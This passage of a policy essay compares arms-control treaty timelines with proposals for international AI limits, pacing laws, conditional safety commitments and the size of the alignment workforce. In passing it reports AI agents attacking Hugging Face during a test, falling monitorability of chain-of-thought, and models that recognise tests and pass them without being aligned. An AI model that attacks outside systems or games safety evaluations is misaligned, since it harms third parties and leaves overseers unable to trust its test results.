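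Two of the opening dates are matters of judgement. For the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the table uses the day the United States submitted a draft to the disarmament committee in Geneva, although Ireland had proposed the idea years earlier. For the Chemical Weapons Convention, it uses the month the Geneva conference set up a working group.

The seven successful negotiations took a median of four years and 11 months. At that pace, talks would have had to open in January 2025 to finish by the end of 2029. Counting only the successes understates how long diplomacy takes. Negotiations on SALT II and the biological weapons protocol each ran for about six and a half years without producing a legally binding agreement. Only five of the ten negotiations led to an agreement that took effect within six and a half years of the start of talks, and only SALT I and the Montreal Protocol did so within the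 roughly three years that remain before the end of 2029. The true odds are probably worse, because the ten are famous cases rather than a random sample and leave out negotiations that ended early without a result.

The latest start date for AI treaty negotiations can shift by years depending on where the count begins for past treaties. The Soviet Union walked out of the INF talks in November 1983 and returned in March 1985. If the count begins with that return, the INF Treaty took three years and two months, which would put the latest start in October 2026. The Montreal Protocol took almost seven years if the count includes work on its parent convention, which began in January 1982.

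### Four stages, some of which can overlap

Before formal bargaining begins, experts settle the technical facts and governments decide what they want. Once negotiators agree on a text, legislatures approve it, and many treaties take effect only after a minimum number of states have joined. Inspectors must also be hired, trained and equipped.

| Stage | A quick example | A slow example |
|---|---|---|
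| Groundwork | Partial Test Ban: experts from both blocs spent seven weeks in 1958 working out how to detect nuclear tests | Montreal Protocol: 12 years from the first paper linking CFCs, the gases in refrigerators and spray cans, to ozone loss |
| Bargaining | Montreal Protocol: nine and a half months | Chemical Weapons Convention: 12 years 10 months |
| Ratification | Partial Test Ban: two months | Chemical Weapons Convention: 4 years 3 months |
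| Building inspection | INF: under six months from the creation of an American inspection agency to the first visits | Chemical Weapons Convention: more than four years of preparation before the first visits |

The four quick examples add up to about 19 months, but no single agreement managed all of them.

Ratification is slow mainly when many states have to join. The Partial Test Ban needed ratification by only three governments, while the Chemical Weapons Convention needed 65 and then a further 180 days. Treaties between two states can also be delayed. The Soviet Union broke up five months after signing START I, and the treaty did not take effect until Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had given up any claim to nuclear weapons. An American president can avoid the two-thirds vote in the Senate by making an agreement that is not submitted as a treaty. Congress approved the SALT I missile freeze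 by an ordinary joint resolution, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was a political commitment that took effect in six months, though the next president abandoned it less than three years later.

For AI, inspection may well be the longest stage, because some ways of checking what a chip has been used for still need years of research. This matters less if engineers start work before the treaty text is ready. Suppose the inspection system takes two years to build. If engineers wait for the text, it must be ready by the end of 2027, and talks as long as SALT I's two and a half years should have opened in mid-2025. If engineers work during the negotiations, talks could open at the start of 2027, leaving the same two and a half years for bargaining and six months for ratification. Working in parallel gains a year and a half and doesn't require any foreign government's consent.

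### Why some talks went quickly

Negotiators often saved time by leaving out what they could not verify. The test ban talks had stalled over underground explosions, which were hard to tell from earthquakes without visiting the site. Washington wanted seven inspections a year and Moscow offered three. In July 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, the two governments and Britain agreed in under two weeks to ban tests in the air, in space and under water, where they could detect tests from a distance. They went on testing underground for nearly three decades. Under SALT I, each side used satellites to count the other's missile launchers. Satellites could not show how many warheads each missile carried, so the agreement set no limit on warheads, and both sides built thousands more.

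The INF Treaty went much further, and negotiators still finished it within three years of the Soviet return to the talks. Mikhail Gorbachev took power in March 1985, and by 1987 both sides had agreed to eliminate an entire class of missile. A total ban is easier to check than a numerical limit, because a single banned missile is a violation.

The Montreal Protocol is the most encouraging precedent for people who want to act before the evidence is complete. Scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, but governments signed the protocol before measurements firmly tied the hole to CFCs. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, had announced its support for international limits in 1986. The first version required only a 50% cut by the end of the 1990s. It also let the parties vote to tighten the cuts without ratifying the treaty again,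 and they did so in 1990.

Like CFCs, advanced AI has few producers, and very large training runs could be counted under a limit. The comparison is weaker for substitutes, because chemical companies expected to sell replacements for CFCs. An AI company that stopped at a training limit would have no similar prospect to offer its investors, though it could still sell its existing models.

Another fast way to negotiate a treaty is to proceed without the reluctant countries. The Oslo Process on cluster munitions, which began in 2007, set a two-year deadline and allowed votes, so no state had a veto. The resulting convention had 111 signatories, but the United States, Russia and China were not among them. A ban on frontier AI training that omitted the United States and China would apply to almost none of the developers doing that training.

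### What the history of inspection suggests

In April 2026 the Alva Myrdal Centre, a nuclear disarmament research centre at Uppsala University, brought together about 60 arms control professionals, young researchers and students for two days to draw lessons for AI from its database of agreements. The resulting essays were written quickly, but they give figures on questions that people usually argue from a few favourite examples.

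*What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, by Tefera, Kumar and colleagues, classifies 128 agreements by how compliance was checked. Nearly 40% had no oversight. States made 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s, and New START, the last agreement limiting the American and Russian long-range arsenals, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Tefera and colleagues conclude that strong inspection requires a moment when rivals feel vulnerable but also trust each other a little. Planners cannot schedule such a moment, but they can have a draft text and working inspection methods ready for it.

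In *Trust but Quantify*, Miars, Riley and colleagues scored the inspection rules of 31 agreements from 0 to 100. They gave the most weight to how many kinds of check an agreement had and how much inspectors could see, and less to whether inspections happened automatically and how much of a weapon's life they covered. That choice of weights is debatable. START I scored 58.69, the INF Treaty 53.74 and the Biological Weapons Convention 18.82. Agreements on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average than the rest, but the politics of the negotiation better explained the exceptions. The United States and the Soviet Union got strong rules because both wanted them and both could insist on them. The Iran deal, which scored 48.82, does not fit this explanation well. Iran accepted intrusive inspection from much stronger countries in return for relief from sanctions, so although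 equal power helps, a large enough reward may substitute for it.

Who inspects also affects the lead time. Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, found that the parties inspected each other in 95% of agreements between two states, while about half of agreements among many states used an international body. They propose a new international body for AI that would continuously monitor electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing, and send inspectors when something looked wrong. Unusual computing activity would trigger an inspection automatically, because states have tended not to demand inspections of a suspect with a powerful ally.

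An international inspectorate is sensible for a treaty with many members, but preparing one for the Chemical Weapons Convention took four years, while setting up the American inspection agency for the INF Treaty took months. If time is short, the United States and China would do better to start with their own inspectors and bring in an international body later. Recruiting will be hard either way. Leklem and Maheshwari estimate that nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000, compared with $500,000 to $3 million for senior engineers at frontier AI companies. They also expect inspection rules for AI to need constant revision, because capabilities change every six to 24 months, whereas the chemical rules of 1997 still largely work.

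### Two plans for AI

The most detailed draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that considers the race to superintelligence likely to end in human extinction. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Aaron Scher and three colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of what Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used for GPT-4, and allow runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations under monitoring. Further training of an existing model would be limited to 10²³ operations.

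So that compliance with these limits can be checked, the draft requires owners to keep any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips where the coalition can monitor it. An H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. Sixteen of them running at half that speed would need about four years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so small unmonitored clusters are not much of a threat on their own. A company with 100,000 H100s running at the same speed would need less than six hours. Inspectors who visited a large data centre only occasionally would therefore also need a record of what its chips did between visits.

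The draft also bans research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. Without this ban, better algorithms would gradually make the limit ineffective, as they would any cap on the number of chips.

People could keep using many present AI systems, and the halt would last until development could continue without the risk of catastrophe. Owners would still have their chips, so a company could resume training fairly quickly, but ending the halt would be difficult because the parties would have to agree that alignment was solved, with less research under way to solve it. Scher and his colleagues think the plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, but that advances in AI could make it less so. They also acknowledge that the political will does not exist yet.

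*AI 2040: Plan A* is a scenario rather than a legal text, and AI Futures Project presents it as a recommendation, "not a prediction". In it, the US and China delay superintelligence by ten years, from 2030 to 2040. Governments negotiate severe limits on AI progress and robot production, yet the world economy still grows roughly 200-fold during the 2030s. The plan is therefore a form of pacing that still allows a great deal of AI. Governments might accept it more readily than MIRI's halt, since nobody has to give up the economic benefits.

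Plan A gives alignment researchers a decade, while MIRI's draft gives them as long as they need. In the middle case, a decade could be enough. At around level 8 or 9 on Martin's scale, it might not be. Governments that had planned for 2040 would then have to agree to further delay just as the economic rewards became enormous.

A reader commenting on the announcement pointed out that Plan A assumes political leaders will have accepted safety researchers' view of AI and of the race with China by 2028. The reader also doubted that governments taking superintelligence so seriously would leave the companies in private hands. Even if leaders do accept that view by 2028, the schedule is tight, because talks that opened at the start of that year would have 24 months before 2030, and the Montreal Protocol took 25 months.

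### Would the checks work?

One objection to any AI treaty is that its chances of failure compound. Inspectors have to find undeclared chips, check what declared chips are doing, account for foreign hardware and detect secret research. If they had, for illustration, an independent 80% chance of succeeding at each task, they would succeed at all four only 41% of the time (0.8⁴).

Multiplying probabilities favors detection when several checks can catch the same violation. A hidden training run needs chips, a building, a lot of electricity and staff who keep quiet. If four independent checks each had an even chance of noticing the run, it would escape all of them about 6% of the time (0.5⁴). Real checks are not fully independent, because a government that controls the electricity company can also intimidate the staff. Still, the multiplication objection is strong only where a single check could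 catch a cheater. In MIRI's draft, that is mostly true of research on algorithms, which needs little hardware.

Others argue that China would cheat, as the Soviet Union did, but the Soviet record is a reason to insist on inspection more than a reason to avoid treaties. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections, and it secretly ran a huge germ weapons programme until the early 1990s. It also built a radar at Krasnoyarsk that violated its 1972 treaty on missile defence, but American satellites spotted the radar during construction in 1983, and Moscow eventually admitted the violation and tore it down.

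AI makes cheating more tempting than it was with missiles. A few hidden missiles would have mattered little between two countries that had thousands, but a hidden project that reached superintelligence might give one side a decisive advantage. If alignment is hard, though, a state that secretly builds a system it cannot control endangers itself along with everyone else, and a government that believes this has much less reason to cheat. A treaty's success therefore depends partly on persuading Beijing and Washington that there is a real chance alignment is hard, and joint alignment experiments could do more to persuade them than another clause about inspections.

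The United States might also be the reluctant party. Trump told reporters in September that America led China "by at least a year, maybe a year and a half", and added, "I'm not looking to open it up", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. A lead of that size would be far from the balance that Miars and colleagues found behind the strongest inspection rules.

The hardest objection to answer is that outsiders cannot check conduct inside a project. Inspectors can count chips, but they cannot easily tell whether a company is testing its models carefully, spending a promised share of its computing power on safety, or avoiding a forbidden line of research. Under the INF Treaty, thirty American inspectors lived for 13 years beside a missile factory at Votkinsk and checked the trucks that left its gate, but forbidden research is harder to recognise than a missile.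 The United States rejected the biological weapons protocol in 2001 partly because it thought inspections would miss cheats while exposing its drug companies' secrets, and AI companies would raise the same complaint.

Resident inspectors, private interviews and protection for whistleblowers would all help. METR's stay at Anthropic showed that outsiders can learn a lot about how a company works when it cooperates, but Anthropic had invited METR and could redact its report. A first treaty should probably set limits only on things inspectors can count, and leave conduct to national regulators. The Partial Test Ban of 1963 was a similar compromise, and the underground testing it left out continued for decades. If an AI treaty left out algorithmic research, that research would steadily weaken the treaty's limits.

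### Where diplomacy stands

American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under the Biden administration. In September 2026 China's commerce ministry announced a new dialogue after Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, according to Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. Later that week Trump received Xi Jinping in Washington, and the two governments announced a standing dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. They described what they had set up differently. In the official texts quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), Washington refers to "super intelligence" throughout and Beijing to AI. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was also unclear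 which incidents would be serious enough to report.

People have compared the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, which the two sides agreed on in June 1963, only weeks before the Partial Test Ban. But the test ban talks were almost five years old by then, and the hotline did not limit weapons. An incident channel for AI would be useful even if alignment is easy, because AI systems can still cause accidents and cyberattacks, but it would not restrict anyone's training runs.

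Roytburg reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed to the UN Security Council that week that countries begin with a small agreement they could all accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. They would then build ways to verify each other's commitments, and after that set up a global alert system. Starting small follows the Montreal pattern, although such a ban would give inspectors little practice at checking training runs.

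In early November Bessent said that he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. That exchange would lay groundwork for a treaty, because states that test models in the same way can later agree on a limit defined by test results.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination to prevent safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi says US should do ‘right thing’ on Taiwan* (2026). The next day Trump told reporters that they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no detail on what the guardrails would be or when negotiations on them would start. Bessent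 described a narrower understanding, that humans must take part in any decision to launch a major military operation. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes this understanding. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

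The two countries are therefore still laying the groundwork. They have talked about accidents and military command, but there is no public sign of talks on training limits. Trump still opposes what he calls "globalist regulation" of AI. His Commerce Department tightened the limits on China's access to advanced chips the week of the Shenzhen meeting, and Bessent argued that American companies must keep their lead. But Trump was rejecting guardrails of any sort as recently as September, so his promise of joint guardrails is a change, if he keeps it.

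Countries outside the rivalry also want a say. In July China launched a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 members, none of them a major Western democracy. Pakistan, a member, warned the Security Council that safety must not become a means of denying technology to others. The negotiators of the Non-Proliferation Treaty met a similar demand by promising help with civilian nuclear power, and an AI treaty with many members would probably need to offer something similar, such as access to computing power.

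Britain is trying to turn the discussion into an agreement. On 30 November its prime minister, Andy Burnham, cited a letter in which the UK AI Security Institute reported "no reliable evidence" that present safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. This is in effect an official statement that nobody can rule out the middle or hard case. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* describes his proposed "Manchester Compact", which would commit countries to human control of AI, openness about risks, independent assessment and public benefit, but does not include a limit on training. The institute plans to publish draft technical standards before the G20, the group of major economies, meets in Miami in December, where Trump and Xi expect to see each other again.

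Burnham hopes to conclude the compact when Britain hosts the G20 summit on 27 and 28 November 2027, but he told Parliament that the world could not wait until then to act, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. If governments used that summit only to open talks on binding limits, they would have to move as fast as the negotiators of the Montreal Protocol to bring those limits into force by the end of 2029.

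## Can rules be written now that take effect only if danger appears?

Governments that refuse to limit AI training today might still agree on what they would do if a particular danger appeared. A conditional commitment is a promise or law made now that takes effect only if a stated condition is met. People who expect alignment to be easy can accept one because they expect it never to restrict them, and people who expect alignment to be hard get to settle the argument before an emergency.

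A conditional commitment has four parts. The trigger is the event that activates it, such as a model becoming able to guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon. The test is how somebody finds out that the trigger has occurred. The response is what the developer must then do, such as keeping the model off the market until its safeguards withstand attack. Enforcement is how somebody makes an unwilling developer carry out the response.

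AI companies began writing such commitments in 2023, and the early ones were vague. Karnofsky (2024) defended this vagueness in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, arguing that research on AI risk could take decades to mature and that detailed regulation written before then might be badly designed. He wanted companies to develop safety rules the way they develop products, by releasing an early version, finding its faults and improving it. He suggested that critics judge a company less by the rigor of its first draft than by how often it revises the draft and whether it settles the questions it listed as open.

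A rule that a company can revise suits a problem of unknown difficulty, as long as the revisions follow the evidence. But the company can also revise the rule because following it has become expensive.

### What happened to the companies' own triggers

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training more capable models if it could not meet its own safety requirements for them. It rewrote the policy in February 2026. Transformer reported in *The end of voluntary pauses* that the company had dropped the pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

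Few companies have such a lead. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote in November that the leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". The revised promise is therefore weakest in a close race, which is also when a company is most tempted to cut corners. Anthropic's reasoning has some merit, though, since one company stopping prevents little if a careless rival continues.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework ranks dangerous abilities as High or Critical. The 2025 version required the company to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stronger controls. It classified the model as Critical on 1 September and began releasing it to selected customers two days later. It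 reserved the full hacking abilities for a small group of testers.

The trigger worked, in that OpenAI announced an unwelcome result and restricted its own work. But the release came only 27 days after the first warning. OpenAI ran the tests, chose the safeguards and decided they were good enough, and nobody outside the company could have blocked the release under the framework.

The older frameworks also applied too late in a model's life, as OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted in September, according to Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. He said they focused on releasing finished models, and that OpenAI now writes a safety case, an explicit argument that the work is safe, before any large reinforcement learning run that it expects to make a model much more capable. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, which shows why the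 timing matters.

### How long a law takes

A law can bind companies that would rather not be bound, but it takes years to arrive.

| Law | Proposed | Signed | Enforceable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | April 2021 | June 2024 | August 2026 | 5 years 3 months |
| EU AI Act, main rules for high-risk uses | April 2021 | June 2024 | December 2027, after a delay | 6 years 7 months |
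| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 1 year |
| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 | 1 year 10 months |

California's year is flattering, because its governor had vetoed a stronger bill in 2024. Counted from that bill, the state took almost two years.

If Congress took up a frontier AI bill in January 2027 and moved at New York's pace, the law would take effect in November 2028, eight months after OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher. At Europe's pace, it would take effect in 2032.

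The European rules include a trigger, a presumption that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, or the Commission can fine it. The American state laws require less. California's mainly requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. Anthropic had supported these laws, but its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, concluded that such transparency was no longer enough.

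In a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei argued that because laws take time, companies should agree on standards voluntarily while legislators work.

### The proposals of 2026

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter with 1,171 signatures, including those of Amodei and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki. They warned that automated research might outrun people's ability to understand or control AI, and that competition stops any one company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the American government to back an international effort to build the tools that a slowdown would need, but did not ask for a slowdown itself. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, quotes Dean Ball, who signed, as saying that the slowdown he had in mind would be temporary and that progress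 would still be much faster than today's.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) went further in September, giving two reasons for slowing down: AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a misaligned group of agents might do with greater abilities. Amodei thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. He argued that today's models are full of useful evidence, and that studying them for an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His argument matches the economists' condition for a worthwhile delay, which is that the decision maker learns something during it.

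Amodei proposed that companies accept embedded evaluators, that companies in democratic countries then agree on common standards and limits, and that governments seek a global arrangement. Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company with roughly an employee's access. They check whether the company keeps its safety promises, and they can examine training as well as finished models. Bank supervisors sometimes work this way. Anthropic immediately committed to embedded evaluators, and OpenAI followed. But Mowshowitz thinks the companies already give evaluators less access than employees have, because even well-meaning companies have trade secrets to protect.

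On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. The auditor or committee could test for danger, but the accord sets no trigger for action and requires no response.

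Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, set out five principles for a law:

- Developers would assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it or using it internally, as well as before release.
- Government agencies or licensed private bodies would test models, and the government could block training or release if the risk was unacceptable.
- Every frontier company would have embedded evaluators.
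- For a time after training a significantly more capable model, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, a company could not use it to improve future models.
- An agency would set capability thresholds, each with its own safety requirements, and block any model that passed a threshold without meeting them.

The last principle comes closest to a full conditional commitment. According to the summary in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, the agency could block even a model that posed no imminent danger.

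Anthropic will try a weaker version of the waiting period itself. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making later models more capable. It has also moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if safety and security work had not progressed enough by January.

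Outsiders cannot confirm much of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, and that Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of "more than a month" in the prospectus for its stock market listing in October. The post accepts that the schedule changed in some way, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. That is a rather good reason to put safety promises in documents already regulated by law.

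### What a waiting period would do

Suppose a company needs 180 days to produce each generation of models. A 14-day wait lengthens the cycle by about 8%, and a 90-day wait lengthens it by half. Now suppose AI cuts the work to 30 days. Without a wait, the company could produce about 12 generations a year. A 14-day wait would reduce that to about eight, and a 90-day wait to about three. The rule therefore has little effect while progress is slow and a much larger one if progress becomes very fast, as a speed limit should. The real effect would be smaller, because the company could keep doing research with its previous model during the wait.

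Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considered the 14-day offer almost too small to discuss. He supposed six more generations would follow once self-improvement took off. Six waits of 14 days would add 12 weeks, while six waits of 90 days would add almost 18 months, within the year or two that Amodei thinks could make a large difference. The proposed law might therefore make a difference that Anthropic's own trial would not.

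Exemptions could weaken either version. Anthropic exempts alignment, security and safety work, and it decides for itself what counts. A company could also release many small improvements and claim that none was significant. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) propose a way to avoid the first problem. Under one of their four options for American law, a company would have to spend a minimum share of its computing power, for example 25%, on safety work whose code and results it publishes, and at least 70% on serving outside customers. Auditors would not need to judge whether the published research was really about safety, because a company would be reluctant to publish its best ideas for making models more capable.

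Their other options are a temporary halt, a rule that companies may automate AI research only with models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier, and a cap on risk as estimated by independent assessors. They consider the risk cap the best of the four if officials run it well, since a company could lower its estimated risk by choosing a safer but less efficient design. Their example is a cap of a 1% chance of existential catastrophe a month. Over two years that adds up to about 21% (1 − 0.99²⁴), so even a cap that sounds strict would allow a great deal of danger if it lasted. A cap also requires far more precise risk estimates than anyone can now make.

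Lifland and colleagues think the government could impose some form of pacing today with little preparation, although preparation would make it cheaper and more effective. If so, the steps that take years are passing the law and building a trustworthy test. Agencies can start on the test before Congress acts.

### What to measure

Many laws use the number of training operations as a trigger, because officials can estimate it before training starts. But a fixed threshold becomes outdated as algorithms improve. California and New York set their thresholds at 10²⁶ operations, and the largest current models use around 10²⁷. At the rate of improvement that Ho and colleagues estimated, in a little over two years a model as capable as today's best would take fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

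In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki proposes a replacement that compares models by how well they predict text they have not seen. A model's log-perplexity over N tokens is −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and lower scores are better. Assuming natural logarithms, as is usual, a score of 0.69 means that the model typically gives the right token a probability of about one half. The scores below come from OpenAI's tests on its own code.

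| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | What OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Useful reasoning in text |
| 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% | Unknown, but Pachocki expects further transformative abilities |

Pachocki wants companies to agree not to cross a limit on this scale until they reach a concrete milestone in monitoring, such as a method to replace reading the chain of thought. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* adds that the limits should rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. It also says the first limit should concern monitorability, which fell with Astra.

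Perplexity has a serious flaw as a trigger because it measures only pretraining. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, though they were released almost three years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress between them came from further training and from teaching models to reason. A limit set slightly below GPT-4's score could therefore have missed the whole rise of reasoning models. Pachocki acknowledges this, and also that scores are hard to compare because companies use different data. He adds that nobody knows the lowest possible score, and that small gains near it will mean larger jumps in ability.

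Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that OpenAI has not said where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that crossed it. OpenAI wants an agreement between companies, whereas Amodei wants a law.

| Commitment | Trigger | Who tests | Response | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's trial | A model that advances the frontier | Anthropic | No capability research with it for 14 days | Anthropic |
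| Amodei's thresholds | A capability level set by an agency | Agency or licensed testers | No training or release until the model meets the requirements | The agency |
| OpenAI's limits | Perplexity and other measures, level not stated | Not stated | No further progress without adequate monitoring | Not stated |
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ operations | Developer, with checks by the Commission | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports | The Commission, through fines |

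Companies can also game what they report. Mowshowitz doubts anyone could specify a risk report that a determined company would find hard to game. He says Anthropic already writes one framework to satisfy California's law and another for its own use.

### Capability is not difficulty

All these triggers measure what a model can do. They would fire at the same moment whether alignment is easy or hard, because a model's ability to write exploits or do research is weak evidence of whether it pursues the goals its developers intended.

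This makes it difficult to decide where to set the trigger, which has to fire early enough for the response to work before the danger arrives. If the relevant ability doubles every five months and the response takes ten months, the trigger must be set at a quarter of the dangerous level. If outsiders also learn of the result four months late, as they did with METR's view of Anthropic's July models, it must be set at about a seventh. But nobody knows the dangerous level, which depends on how hard alignment is. A cautious government would choose a low trigger, which would keep interrupting harmless work if alignment turned out to be easy.

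A rule can adapt to how hard alignment turns out to be if it lets a developer continue only after showing that it can align and monitor its model. If alignment is easy, the delay is short. If it is moderately hard, the delay lasts until the research succeeds, and if it is so hard that the developer can never show this, the rule becomes a ban. A fixed waiting period is easier to write but less valuable, because it is equally long in every case.

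The demonstration itself is the weak point, because a model that recognises tests might pass them without being aligned. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project similarly argue, as reported by the progressive news site Common Dreams, that scientists cannot reliably determine how dangerous a model will be, so regulating models one at a time would let companies continue dangerously with official approval.

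### A ban, or no rule at all

Critics who accept this argument want to stop instead. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced development until federal rules exist. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, told TechCrunch that nothing in Amodei's plan would prevent a dramatic acceleration from today's pace. Amodei replies that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might then build AI first and he believes companies can build it safely. He has not shown that companies can do so, and whether they can depends on how difficult alignment is.

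A ban would still face part of the measurement problem, because officials would need to decide which systems surpass human abilities. They could set the limit well below the dangerous level and accept the lost benefits. That would be a good trade if alignment is likely to be hard, but otherwise it would give up too much.

Other critics think the rules would do harm by protecting large companies. David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science advisers, said that Anthropic's lobbyists were promoting a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, about a hundredth of what the largest models use. A start-up that adapted an openly available model of that size could then face all the rules, according to OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?*. The complaint is fair, but it concerns only the threshold. Legislators could meet it by exempting companies that only adapt other people's models, while keeping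 the threshold low enough to remain useful after a few years of better algorithms. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, worries about the same conflict of interest, but he welcomes regulation and doubts that a company winning the race should help design it.

Hot Air also objects that an American law would not bind Chinese developers such as Moonshot AI, whose November model ranked just behind Astra on one index. Lifland and colleagues answer that slower American progress would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to copy and less advanced methods to steal. That is probably true while China is behind, though less so as it catches up.

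The doubt about Anthropic's sincerity is easier to resolve. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who helped write the case for building regulatory capacity early, agreed with many of Amodei's proposals. But he said the only federal bill Anthropic had supported was an industry draft in October. The draft would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only if catastrophic harm was imminent, a restriction that Amodei's fifth principle rejects. Bullock suggested writing the strong bill that the essay describes and having Anthropic say publicly whether it supports it.

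## How early must the alignment research workforce grow?

If a rule lets developers continue only after showing that their models are aligned, qualified people must judge whether they have shown it. Treaty negotiators, government testers and the companies all draw their technical experts from the same small group. How early this group must grow depends on how long it takes to train a researcher and whether human researchers will still matter once AI does most of the research.

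### How many researchers there are

In September 2025 about 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety, which includes alignment, tests for dangerous abilities and methods for examining a model's internal workings. Roughly 500 more worked on policy, forecasting and advocacy. Both figures are sums of staff estimates for 68 technical organisations and 45 others, based largely on their websites. A similar count for 2022 gave 300 technical workers and 100 others. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* (April 2026) estimates that about 100 researchers worked full time on catastrophic AI risk in 2018, when OpenAI introduced its first GPT model, and six times as many by 2025. Its 2025 figure probably comes from the September 2025 count.

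Doubling in three years requires growth of 26% a year. A curve fitted to the technical workforce since 2010 gives 21%, which doubles the field about every 3.6 years. At that rate, the 600 would become nearly 1,000 by March 2028, OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher. OpenAI planned to almost double its whole staff during 2026 (Tetley, 2026, *OpenAI plans to almost double its headcount this year, FT says*).

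The 2025 count leaves out many academics who work on safety but don't belong to a safety organisation, and it seems to miss most Chinese groups. It lists 10 people at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, while one of the centre's researchers estimated 18. It lists only 85 at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind combined.

A count of the companies' own staff was much higher. Parmy Olson's March 2026 Mint column *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* reported 373 full-time safety staff at those three companies and xAI, about 3.4% of their more than 11,000 employees. The companies had declined to give Olson figures, so the research firm Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. It counted generously, including temporary fellows and people who report bugs for a reward. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic still called the estimates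 too low, but gave no numbers.

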